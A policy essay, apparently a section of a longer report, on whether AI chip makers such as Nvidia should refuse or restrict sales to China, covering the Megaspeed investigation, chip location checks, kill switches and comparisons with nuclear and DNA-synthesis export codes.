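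Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the illustrative price of $30,000 used earlier, that would be about 80,000 chips. These sales made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Total revenue grew by $19.6 billion from the previous quarter, roughly eight times the value of the licensed sales to China.

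On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping" the licensed Hopper products to China and that the company's forecast included no such sales. Huang had resigned the week before. Kress did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent.

### Whether the halt was voluntary restraint

Nvidia's halt to some chip sales to China seems to qualify, formally, as voluntary restraint. The US government had earlier approved the sales, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026). It announced new rules the day before the halt, but these covered data centres outside China that serve Chinese customers and did not ban the licensed sales to China itself.

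But 600,000 chips were already held up in Hong Kong, and many of any further shipments would probably have been held up there too. Beijing was letting some chips in, so Nvidia may have given up some sales, though perhaps far fewer than its licences allowed.

Several motives fit the timing better than concern about how buyers would use the chips. Nvidia was under political pressure. CBS News connects the heightened scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales with reports of a past relationship between Huang and a suspected Chinese spy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, on "national security dynamics" changing the company's market. A company in that position might stop a small and controversial trade to protect the rest of its business. Leybold also acted under pressure, but it published its reasons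 and the rules it would follow.

Nvidia may also have had commercial reasons. The H200 is an older chip, and the United States charged a 25% tariff on H200s passing through the country on their way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Kress pointed to a backlog of orders for newer chips to explain why the new American rules would not hurt total revenue. If factories are full, it makes sense to stop making an older chip for a market whose government may block it.

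The halt is therefore voluntary restraint only in a formal sense, and it is poor evidence that a chip maker will give up profitable sales out of concern about an arms race. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing opened its market while the licences remained valid and Nvidia still refused to ship, because the company would then plainly be giving up sales. It would be stronger still if Nvidia explained which uses worried it and applied the same rule to similar buyers in other countries. If Nvidia resumed shipments as soon as Beijing let the chips in, the halt would look like an ordinary response to weak demand.

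The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong match about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend 950s in arithmetic speed, or 80% of the AI chips that Huawei is likely to make in 2026. If Chinese buyers already own them, Beijing can add that computing power to China's supply whenever it likes, regardless of Nvidia's halt. If Nvidia or its distributors still own them, the company could send them to customers elsewhere, which would reduce China's potential supply much more than ending a trade of 80,000 chips a quarter.

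### The innocent buyer who is refused

Any refusal policy will harm some buyers who have done nothing wrong. A hospital that loses an order may have to postpone a diagnostic service, and it gets no compensation if the seller was mistaken. The usual defence is that nobody has a right to buy a particular company's products. That is reasonable when customers can buy elsewhere, but much weaker when one company sells most of the best chips.

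The chip shortage makes the problem worse, because a seller that wrongly refuses a hospital can easily find another customer. The hospital loses a great deal and the seller almost nothing, so the seller has little commercial reason to investigate carefully. The loss $L$ in the earlier formula must therefore include the buyer's loss. If the seller counts only its own lost profit, $L$ is close to zero and the seller will refuse at the slightest doubt.

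A fair seller would tell the buyer what kind of concern it has and what evidence would resolve it, and would let someone who wasn't involved in the decision review it. It can't reveal everything, because a dishonest buyer would learn which answers to change. But it can usually say that it needs to know who the tenants are, or why the order is so large, without explaining how it became suspicious. Where possible, it should offer an alternative to refusal. For example, a hospital that can't prove where its chips will go could rent the same computing power from a cloud company that screens its customers.

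Leybold's treatment of Soreq raises a harder question of fairness, because the pumps were already in place. A customer that has built its work around a supplier's equipment loses more from a refusal than a new customer does, and has had no warning. But control over spare parts is often the only influence a seller still has. A company that wants to be able to refuse parts later should say so before the first sale, so that buyers can decide whether to accept the risk.

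### Judging buyers by nationality

Anthropic's rule excludes a Chinese-owned shop in Singapore along with a company that works for the Chinese army. The case for such a rule is that ownership affects what a government can make a company do. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so even an honest Chinese company might have to hand over its computing power or its models. Sellers can also check a customer's ownership more easily than its intentions.

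But a rule based on ownership excludes the shop, even though the state may never ask it for anything, and admits a company with no Chinese owners that rents chips to a military laboratory through a middleman. It may also encourage prejudice against people of Chinese origin. China's legal power over its companies gives a seller no good reason to treat a Chinese-born engineer's start-up in Toronto differently from any other.

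Leybold's charter relied partly on whether a country had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted full inspection. A government could meet that test by changing its conduct, which makes it fairer than a test of nationality. But Leybold also refused dual-use sales to Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria, which had all signed, because Western governments suspected them of wanting nuclear weapons. Iraq had shown that a country could sign the treaty and still pursue them.

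A chip maker can decide how closely to examine a buyer based on who owns it, then decide whether to sell based on how the buyer behaves. A Chinese-owned company outside China might have to accept site visits, smaller batches or rented chips at first, and could earn larger orders through good conduct. This approach would be harder to defend for buyers inside China, where the state could stop the visits or take over the chips. If the seller can't check how a buyer there behaves, it may have to base its decision on the government's conduct instead.

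### The power to choose winners

When a dominant chip maker rations its products, it helps decide which AI companies succeed. A developer that gets 50,000 chips this year can train models that a rival with 5,000 can't. The chip maker may have its own reasons to favour some customers. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in CoreWeave, one of the neoclouds that compete for its chips. A chip maker could cite safety when it refuses a sale, even if its real aim is to help a business partner or punish a customer that is designing its own chips.

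Governments also favour some buyers over others. When Washington approved ten buyers for the H200, it gave them an advantage over every Chinese start-up left off the list, some of which would have had to rent access to the chips from the ten. Large companies are easier to screen, so even an impartial seller will tend to concentrate supply among them.

The way a seller rations chips also affects who gets them. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and orders for 150,000. If it sells to the highest bidders, the richest developers get everything they want. If it gives everyone two-thirds of what they ordered, a buyer that needs 20,000 chips will learn to order 30,000. A queue favors whoever ordered first, which may again be the largest companies. To protect hospitals and universities, the seller could set aside a fixed number of chips for them, say 10,000, and divide the rest by a method it announces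 in advance.

Publishing the method would make abuse easier to spot, though the seller would keep its power. The company could state which uses lead to refusal and report how many orders it had refused for each. An outside auditor could then check whether the company's business partners had received more than the method allowed.

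## Finding out where chips go after the first sale

A seller that turns away a weapons laboratory achieves little if the laboratory gets the same chips through a customer the seller did supply. That customer might resell the chips or rent them to the laboratory over the internet. Either one raises the substitution rate in the earlier calculation. If a laboratory loses an order for 5,000 chips and then rents 3,000 of the same seller's chips from a neocloud, it has replaced 60% of the order.

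Inspectors can detect resale by finding that chips are missing, but rented chips stay where they should be, so inspectors can detect rental only from records of who uses the chips.

### What investigators know about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore AI cloud company that American officials have investigated, shows how hard it is to track chips after a sale. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen described it as an obscure offshoot of a Chinese gaming company that began growing quickly in 2023, when Alice Huang took control. Citing Bloomberg, he said it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

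The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint November statement. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

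Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed send chips to China? | Investigators suspect it; Nvidia says its site visits found no evidence |
| Did Megaspeed's affiliates send any? | Nvidia says it is still learning from news reports who the affiliates are |
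| Did Nvidia's Blackwell chips reach China? | News reports say they did; Nvidia says it can't yet draw a conclusion |
| Who owned Megaspeed? | A senator named Alice Huang's holding company; Jensen Huang recalled a Singaporean owner and had never heard of the holding company |

The buyer's ownership affects whether the sales were lawful, because since October 2023 American export controls have covered companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere.

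### What Huang told the Senate

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks quoted the remark in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in 2026. Huang argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and nobody can carry it off in a backpack, but freight companies move heavier machines every day. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in the same month, though it is unclear whether the request came before or after his remark. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he testified on 3 December 2026 that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

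Criminal cases have since made the 2025 position untenable. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). By November the government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. These charges are not convictions, but the number of cases suggests that diversion is an established trade.

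Huang still distanced Nvidia from the smugglers, explaining that it sells chips to computer companies, which combine them with other companies' parts to build machines, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He accepted that some of those machines end up in Chinese hands but had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers don't send them there, CBS News reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

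Nvidia had direct dealings with Megaspeed, although chip designers often have no contract with the end user. Jensen Huang testified that he met Alice Huang in late 2023 at a dinner Nvidia held in Southeast Asia for new cloud customers, according to Decoding Fox News. Nvidia also inspected Megaspeed's data centres and later cut off its supply. A company that can inspect a buyer's sites and cut off its supply has leverage over that buyer, even if another company sold it the chips. Under the UN Guiding Principles, it would be expected to use that leverage.

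### What Nvidia should have known

Nvidia's defence is that it didn't know of any diversion. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials told the company and when. Nvidia stopped selling within about a month of the May 2025 records request, so its conduct before that request matters more than its conduct afterwards.

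Van Ho's test excuses ignorance only if no reasonable check would have revealed the problem. Several warning signs were visible early. Megaspeed had a Chinese corporate past and a new owner, and it grew very quickly just after the United States tightened its rules. The chips it ordered would also have needed a lot of electricity. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, its $4.6 billion in orders would buy 115,000 chips. At 700 watts each, those would need about 80 megawatts before cooling. Nvidia could have asked Megaspeed to show where that power came from at each site.

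None of this proves diversion, and Huang had a fair answer to part of it. He said almost all the executives at the 2023 dinner came from young companies. Neoclouds are a new kind of business, so a seller that refused companies for being young would have refused nearly all of them. It is better to supply a young company with huge orders in stages.

Staged supply might have exposed a problem sooner, because Megaspeed's behaviour during inspections eventually worried Nvidia. According to Mollman, Huang told the senators that the company had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of its boxes. Yet Huang also said that Nvidia had compared the equipment in the data centres with its shipping records and found nothing to support the allegations. That comparison could have included the boxes only if Megaspeed opened them later or Nvidia identified their contents some other way. A count at Megaspeed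 would also leave out chips held by affiliates Nvidia had not heard of.

On the public evidence, Nvidia should probably have asked harder questions about ownership and electricity before it supplied Megaspeed with billions of dollars of hardware. The answers might not have revealed smuggling, since nobody has yet established that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

### The checks a seller can use

| Check | Can it reveal resale? | Can it reveal a forbidden tenant? | Main weakness |
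|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | No, but they give the seller rights when it finds out | No, but they can require screening | They bind only the companies that sign |
| Site visits | Yes, if inspectors choose what to examine | Only if they can see customer records | Chips can move after the visit |
| Telemetry (automatic reports from the chip) | Yes, if the reports stop or come from somewhere unexpected | Rarely | The operator can switch it off |
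| Location verification | Yes | No | A silent chip may be stolen or merely broken |
| Limits on remote access | No | Yes | The cloud company has to enforce them |
| Remote disabling | No, but it makes a diverted chip useless | No, but it can cut the tenant off | An attacker or a government could misuse it |

A contract can forbid resale, require the buyer to screen the customers who rent its chips, and give the seller a right to inspect. But when Nvidia sells to a server maker, their contract doesn't bind the neocloud that eventually buys the server. To bind the neocloud, Nvidia has to require the server maker to put the same terms in its own contracts, and so on down the chain. Nvidia also needs a penalty that would matter to a distant buyer, such as losing repairs, software support and future supply.

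Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every chip at a site. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and 500 of them, or 5%, are missing. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all of them are present is only 0.95^60, or about 5%. If just 100 chips are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance of detecting the loss. This works only if the inspector chooses which chips to check. If the operator can keep certain boxes closed, it can record the missing chips as being in those boxes, and no sample of the rest will reveal the loss. A refusal to open a box should therefore count as a failed inspection until the operator puts it right.

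The inspector also has to check each chip's identity, not just count machines, because an operator could replace missing chips with other equipment. Even a perfect count only shows what was there on the day of the inspection.

### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Cloud companies are much better placed than chip makers to find out who is renting chips, because they can see their customers' accounts. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer that rented 2,048 chips for weeks, as many as DeepSeek used to train a leading model. It could ask the customer who owns it and what the chips are for without reading the customer's data.

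Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies is meant to prevent this. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security considers to have an unusually high risk of diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Licensing lets officials ask about a data centre's tenants before the chips arrive, while they can still refuse the export.

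Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide. If that means it asks for the same screening in countries where the law doesn't require it, a tenant turned away in Malaysia would find it harder to sign up in a country with looser rules.

A tenant can evade screening by hiding behind another company or by dividing its work among several cloud companies, none of which sees the whole. The cloud company also earns money from every tenant it accepts, so a chip maker could give it a reason to look closely by making each new shipment depend on an outside audit of its customer records. None of that helps if the cloud company is itself dishonest, as investigators suspect of Megaspeed, and the chip maker then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the cloud company's word.

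### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification uses technical checks to confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is. Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre, and its signals can be faked. The more promising method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal can travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be.

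1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the maker stored in it at the factory, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered. Because the number is random, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The server converts the time taken into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

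Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives 1 millisecond after the question left, the signal has travelled at most 200 km in total. It had to go there and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. In general, if the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds and the chip needs at least $p$ milliseconds to sign, the distance $d$ in kilometres satisfies:

$$d \le \frac{200\,(t-p)}{2} = 100\,(t-p)$$

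If a chip's reply takes 8 milliseconds, 5 of them for signing, the chip is within 300 km of the server. If the server didn't subtract the signing time, it could only place the chip within 800 km. But the 300 km limit holds only if the owner can't make the chip sign faster than the server assumes.

The test gives only a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and busy connections add delay. These can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so the server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest response. Several servers in different cities narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

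Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious tester would take a 1 millisecond reply to mean the chip is within 150 km, rather than 100 km. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer in its place.

The accuracy a seller needs depends on where the chip is supposed to be. The nearest part of mainland China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would take nearly 20 milliseconds to make the round trip. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China, even allowing for radio links. Hanoi is harder because it is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China using a single server in Hanoi, the seller would need a response within about 1.5 milliseconds, after subtracting the signing time. Ordinary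 network delays could easily make a chip that really is there fail the test.

The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip hasn't left Singapore for China, but it can't distinguish between places as close together as Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor, which are separated by a narrow strait. Even if a chip passes every test in Singapore, a customer in Beijing may be renting it remotely.

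### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

Nvidia introduced its own monitoring tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. In December of that year, Reuters reported that installation was optional and that the tool would estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia marketed it as a free service for managing large numbers of chips. Martin cites a May 2026 company blog post that advertised a map of the customer's GPUs, warnings about faulty equipment, and cryptographic checks that nobody had tampered with the chips.

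On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. It said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and that it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia also created new oversight posts. The announcement came the day before House members questioned Huang in private. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

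Nvidia's requirement is a lasting condition on sales. It is sensible because neoclouds rent to many tenants and are often young companies. Nvidia introduced it when Congress was already considering a bill to make businesses track their chips, so it may reflect political pressure more than Nvidia's view of its responsibilities, though it can be useful either way.

Fleet Intelligence still covers only a small share of Nvidia's chips. It covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement. Somala and Bye estimate Nvidia's 2026 production at about 6 million chips, so the tool covered the equivalent of less than 2% of one year's output. Many of the chips it doesn't cover belong to large American cloud companies, where diversion is probably less likely, but the requirement also leaves out American neoclouds, universities and ordinary businesses.

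More importantly, a neocloud's monitoring software can't detect the diversion of a server that never reaches a neocloud. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege smuggling by people connected with a manufacturer, whom such software would not have caught.

The neocloud also has to keep the software running. If 1% of 100,000 chips are off for repairs at any time, someone has to account for 1,000 chips that aren't reporting their location, and a smuggled chip that has stopped reporting looks the same as a broken one. Nvidia could require the owner to reconnect each chip or show it to an inspector by a set deadline. Without such a rule, the easiest way to evade a location check would be to turn the software off.

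Honest buyers seem willing to accept the tool if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He was less happy about the new licensing rule, which he said added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". A seller could address that complaint by letting a record of clean location reports count towards faster delivery.

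### The dispute over kill switches

Remote disabling would go much further than monitoring. A maker could build a chip that stops working when it receives a command, which critics call a kill switch, or one that needs new permission every few months and slows down without it. The second design would work even on a chip that smugglers had disconnected from the internet, because they could not renew the permission.

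In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it could resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors", or hidden means of access. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had any.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post on 5 August that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that any hidden control would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to look for, in chips that also run hospitals and financial systems. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 American design that encrypted telephone calls but let the government keep a copy of the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, customers distrusted it, and the government abandoned it.

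Reber's argument is persuasive when applied to a secret shutdown switch in the hardware. A fault in the silicon is hard to fix after delivery, and an attacker who learned the command could shut down thousands of data centres at once. Permissions that expire carry a similar danger, because a failure at the office that issues them could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

The argument is weaker against location checks, which only report where a chip is and can't disable it. Reber himself distinguished hardware backdoors from optional features that users control, such as a lost-phone finder. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description while customers could decline it. Neoclouds outside the United States must now accept it to get Nvidia's chips, though they at least know the tool is there.

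Monitoring can also harm honest customers. Reports on how busy a company's chips are could reveal when it is training a large model, and Nvidia has a stake in CoreWeave, which competes with other neoclouds. A maker could reduce the risk by collecting only what the check needs, which is the chip's identity, the time, and whether it is inside the permitted area. An independent organisation could run the servers and pass on only failed checks. Publishing the software's code, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, lets customers see what it sends, but hackers would still have reason to attack any program with privileged access to thousands of machines.

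Chinese buyers also worry because even a perfectly secure tool would tell an American company, and through audits the American government, where their chips are. Beijing's questions about the H20 came less than two months before it told leading companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, and may have been partly a pretext for favouring Huawei. But a buyer who doesn't believe the chips have a hidden switch can still fear that Washington will one day order Nvidia to add one through a software update. Each control that Americans think makes exported chips safer gives such a buyer another reason to choose a domestic chip.

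Renting chips to a buyer the seller doesn't fully trust gives most of the control a kill switch would, because the cloud company can close the account, and it doesn't add a weakness to everyone else's chips. The buyer still depends on a foreign supplier, but it knows this when it signs and hasn't paid for hardware that someone else can turn off.

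## Choosing between acting alone, acting with rivals and asking for a law

Site visits, tenant screening and slower links all work better when every seller uses them, because a buyer who dislikes one seller's conditions can otherwise go to another. A chip maker can impose such limits alone, agree on them with its rivals, or ask the government to impose them on everyone. Some people think the first two options are wrong in principle, because they let companies make decisions that belong to governments.

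### Whether a company should decide

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that an executive who spends a company's money on a public purpose in effect taxes people without having been elected. Deciding which countries may build powerful AI is a public matter, and a government is better informed than a seller and answers to voters.

This objection is fairly weak when a small company declines a sale, because the company isn't defying its government and the buyer can go elsewhere. It is much stronger when one company sells most of the best chips. If Nvidia refused to sell to a whole country, the effect would be close to an embargo, which is normally a government's decision.

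People who want companies to go further than the law reply that the law is slow. Officials took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800, and another 18 months to restrict the H20. Nvidia's engineers knew from the start that the H800 was as fast as the H100 at AI arithmetic. A seller that waits for officials to discover what it already knows is partly responsible for what happens in the meantime.

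Companies also help to write the rules through lobbying, which makes it harder for them to claim that they merely follow the rules.

### Nvidia's appeal to Congress

In its announcement of 30 November 2026, Nvidia expressed "confidence in Congress, working with the Administration, to establish appropriate limits" on which chips go to countries of concern and in what quantities. The position is respectable, but a company that holds it should be willing to accept limits it dislikes, and Nvidia has often fought such limits.

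In January 2025, Nvidia publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule as government overreach. Later that year it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal in the Senate's version of the defence bill. The act would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Nvidia said the act addressed a problem that didn't exist, because it never deprived American customers to serve others. Congress left the proposal out of the final bill in December 2025. At about the same time, President Trump agreed to H200 sales to China. He had met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week before.

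The timing doesn't prove that Nvidia's lobbying decided either outcome. Other companies lobbied too, and Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have moved them up the queue for chips.

In the same November announcement, Nvidia said it had always supported "first and best access" to chips for American and allied customers. Yet it had opposed a law that would have guaranteed American customers first access. A company can follow a practice and oppose a law requiring it without contradiction, but then it isn't leaving the matter to Congress. In Nvidia's favour, it now supports a law that would give the government clear authority for its new rules on remote access, which could reduce its sales somewhat.

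Lobbying is lawful and often useful, since legislators need engineers to explain what a threshold would do. But a company that helps choose a limit shares responsibility for it. Nvidia's deference to Congress would be more convincing if the company published what it tells officials, including facts that support limiting its sales.

### How market share changes the result

Suppose a group of buyers gets 100,000 chips a year, all equally fast, and one seller stops supplying them. Its rivals can increase their sales to these buyers by up to 20%.

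| Refusing seller's share | Chips it withholds | Chips its rivals add | Fall in supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80,000 | 4,000 | 76,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The largest seller has four times the share of the 20% seller, but its refusal removes 19 times as many chips. It withholds more, and the rivals who might replace its chips are smaller. The 20% seller gives up five sales for every chip it removes from the market. If $m$ is the refusing seller's share and $g$ is the proportion by which rivals can expand, the fall in supply, as a share of the total, is:

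$$m - g(1-m)$$

When the share $m$ is at or below $g/(1+g)$, about 17% in this example, the fall is zero and acting alone only moves sales to rivals.

An agreement can give several medium-sized sellers the same effect on supply as one large seller. Suppose that seller A has 50% of a 100,000-chip market, B has 30% and C has 20%. If A alone refuses to sell, supply falls by 40,000 chips, because B and C replace 10,000 of A's 50,000. If B joins A, supply falls by 76,000, because B withdraws its usual 30,000 chips and the 6,000 it would have added to replace A's. But B gives up those 36,000 sales by joining, so A can't expect B to follow its example without some further reason.

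Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is now small, which would put it near the bottom of the table. But Huawei is short of memory and can sell everything it makes. If rivals could increase supply by only 2%, a seller with 10% of the market that withheld 10,000 chips would still reduce the total sold by about 8,000. A small seller's restraint can therefore reduce supply during a shortage, but the effect may disappear once rivals build more factories.

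A large market share makes a company's restraint in selling effective, but also makes it look more like an embargo. The companies with the best practical case for acting alone are therefore the ones whose decisions most need public oversight.

### The arms-sales talks of 1977–78

In May 1977 President Carter announced that the United States, the largest arms exporter, would reduce its new arms sales to most countries, under the policy that later produced the FX fighters. By going first, he tried to persuade other exporters to cut their sales too, and he accepted that the worldwide trade would shrink only if they cooperated.

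American and Soviet diplomats met four times between December 1977 and December 1978. They made progress on general guidelines but disagreed about where to apply them. The Americans wanted to start with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The Soviets also wanted to discuss East Asia and the Persian Gulf, where Washington had close partners to protect. Carter's advisers were divided, and the American delegation went to the last meeting, in Mexico City, with instructions not to discuss those regions. The talks broke down and never resumed.

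West European exporters had been waiting to see whether Moscow would join before limiting their own sales, so buyers could still turn to them. In early 1977, Carter stopped Israel from selling Ecuador Kfir fighters, which had American engines, and Ecuador bought Mirage F1s from France instead. Even a successful agreement with Moscow would not have prevented that sale.

Carter's policy was an imperfect test of restraint by one supplier, because it exempted NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, and he approved large sales to Iran and Saudi Arabia while it was in force. The comparison with chips is also inexact, since Ecuador had more fighters to choose from than a Chinese developer has advanced chips. But an agreement between Nvidia and AMD would leave out a rival supplier, Huawei, just as the talks with Moscow left out France.

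Governments have cooperated better over nuclear equipment. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that the buyer can't simply try the next country. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found considerable agreement among governments about stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but much less about conventional weapons. AI chips are more like conventional weapons in this respect, since governments that all fear a new nuclear power may still disagree about who should have fast computers.

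### What the nuclear exporters agreed

Companies that build nuclear power stations have their own code, the Principles of Conduct. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, brought them together in 2008, and nine companies from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States adopted the code in 2011 (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2011). By 2016 it had 12 signatories, including Westinghouse, AREVA and Russia's Rusatom Overseas but no Chinese companies, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*.

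The version that the Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters (2015) agreed in Seoul requires a company, before it signs a contract, to make a "reasonable judgment" that the customer's country has, or will have in time, nuclear safety laws, a plan for radioactive waste, and a way to compensate victims of an accident. If serious concerns arise later that its equipment might help to spread nuclear weapons, the company must tell its own government and, where appropriate, the other signatories.

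The code is voluntary and creates no legal duty. Each company applies it through its own procedures, and the signatories meet occasionally to review progress, according to *About NuPoC* (2020) by JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. The code has no penalty for a company that signs a contract it should have refused. Its rules on weapons also rely heavily on governments. If a customer's country leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, the company must consult its own government and follow its instructions.

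Carnegie suspended the project in 2016, which left the code without its organiser, though Japanese manufacturers continued to promote it. State-backed exporters were another weakness. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2017) described Russia's reactor exports as a way to build ties with countries such as Turkey and Egypt, and warned that this could make commercial viability and sound risk assessment secondary. A company that sells for diplomatic reasons has less reason to turn a customer away. Huawei, which matters greatly to Beijing's plans for self-sufficiency, would probably be an equally difficult member of a chip makers' agreement.

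### How DNA makers screen their orders

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian managed to order a piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat. Three years later, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening protocol. According to the trade publication GEN, the five made 80% of all synthesised genes.

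Members of the consortium compare every ordered sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and check the customer. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American biology research group EBRC, reports that the consortium had grown to 23 members. A company must pass a screening test to join, but the consortium doesn't require another test after that. A workshop report, *Testing Sequence Screening*, describes the sequences used in the entry test as significantly out of date.

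The agreement spread a useful practice long before any law required it, but it never reached everyone. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that experts estimate 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, and that nobody formally checks whether the companies that do screen are thorough enough. A company that skips screening doesn't have to pay skilled staff to examine suspicious orders, so it can undercut a careful rival.

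The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the US government issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027. Scientists with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

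Privately funded buyers can still go to a company that doesn't screen. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also warned that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them together (王, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 2026). Large American DNA makers have therefore endorsed a law covering the whole US market. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) announced one such bill in February, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November.

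Companies that ask for regulation may be trying to burden smaller competitors. Hovde and colleagues think this is unlikely among DNA sellers, because screening software is often free and many small companies compete in specialised products. Those reasons don't apply to AI chips, where a few companies dominate and the cost of inspecting data centres abroad could seriously burden a new one.

### What chip makers could copy

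The nuclear exporters' list of things to establish before signing would suit chip makers. Every chip maker could ask a new neocloud who owns it, where it gets its electricity and how it screens tenants. An honest buyer could then prepare the same documents for every seller. DNA makers told Hovde and colleagues that their biggest screening cost came from not knowing how much screening was enough, so a clear common standard might save money.

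Chip makers should also test one another's checks more often than the DNA consortium does, because a company tested only once could pass and then let its checks lapse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is due to test DNA suppliers by trying to get past their screening. A similar tester could set up a front company, order 2,000 chips and see which sellers noticed.

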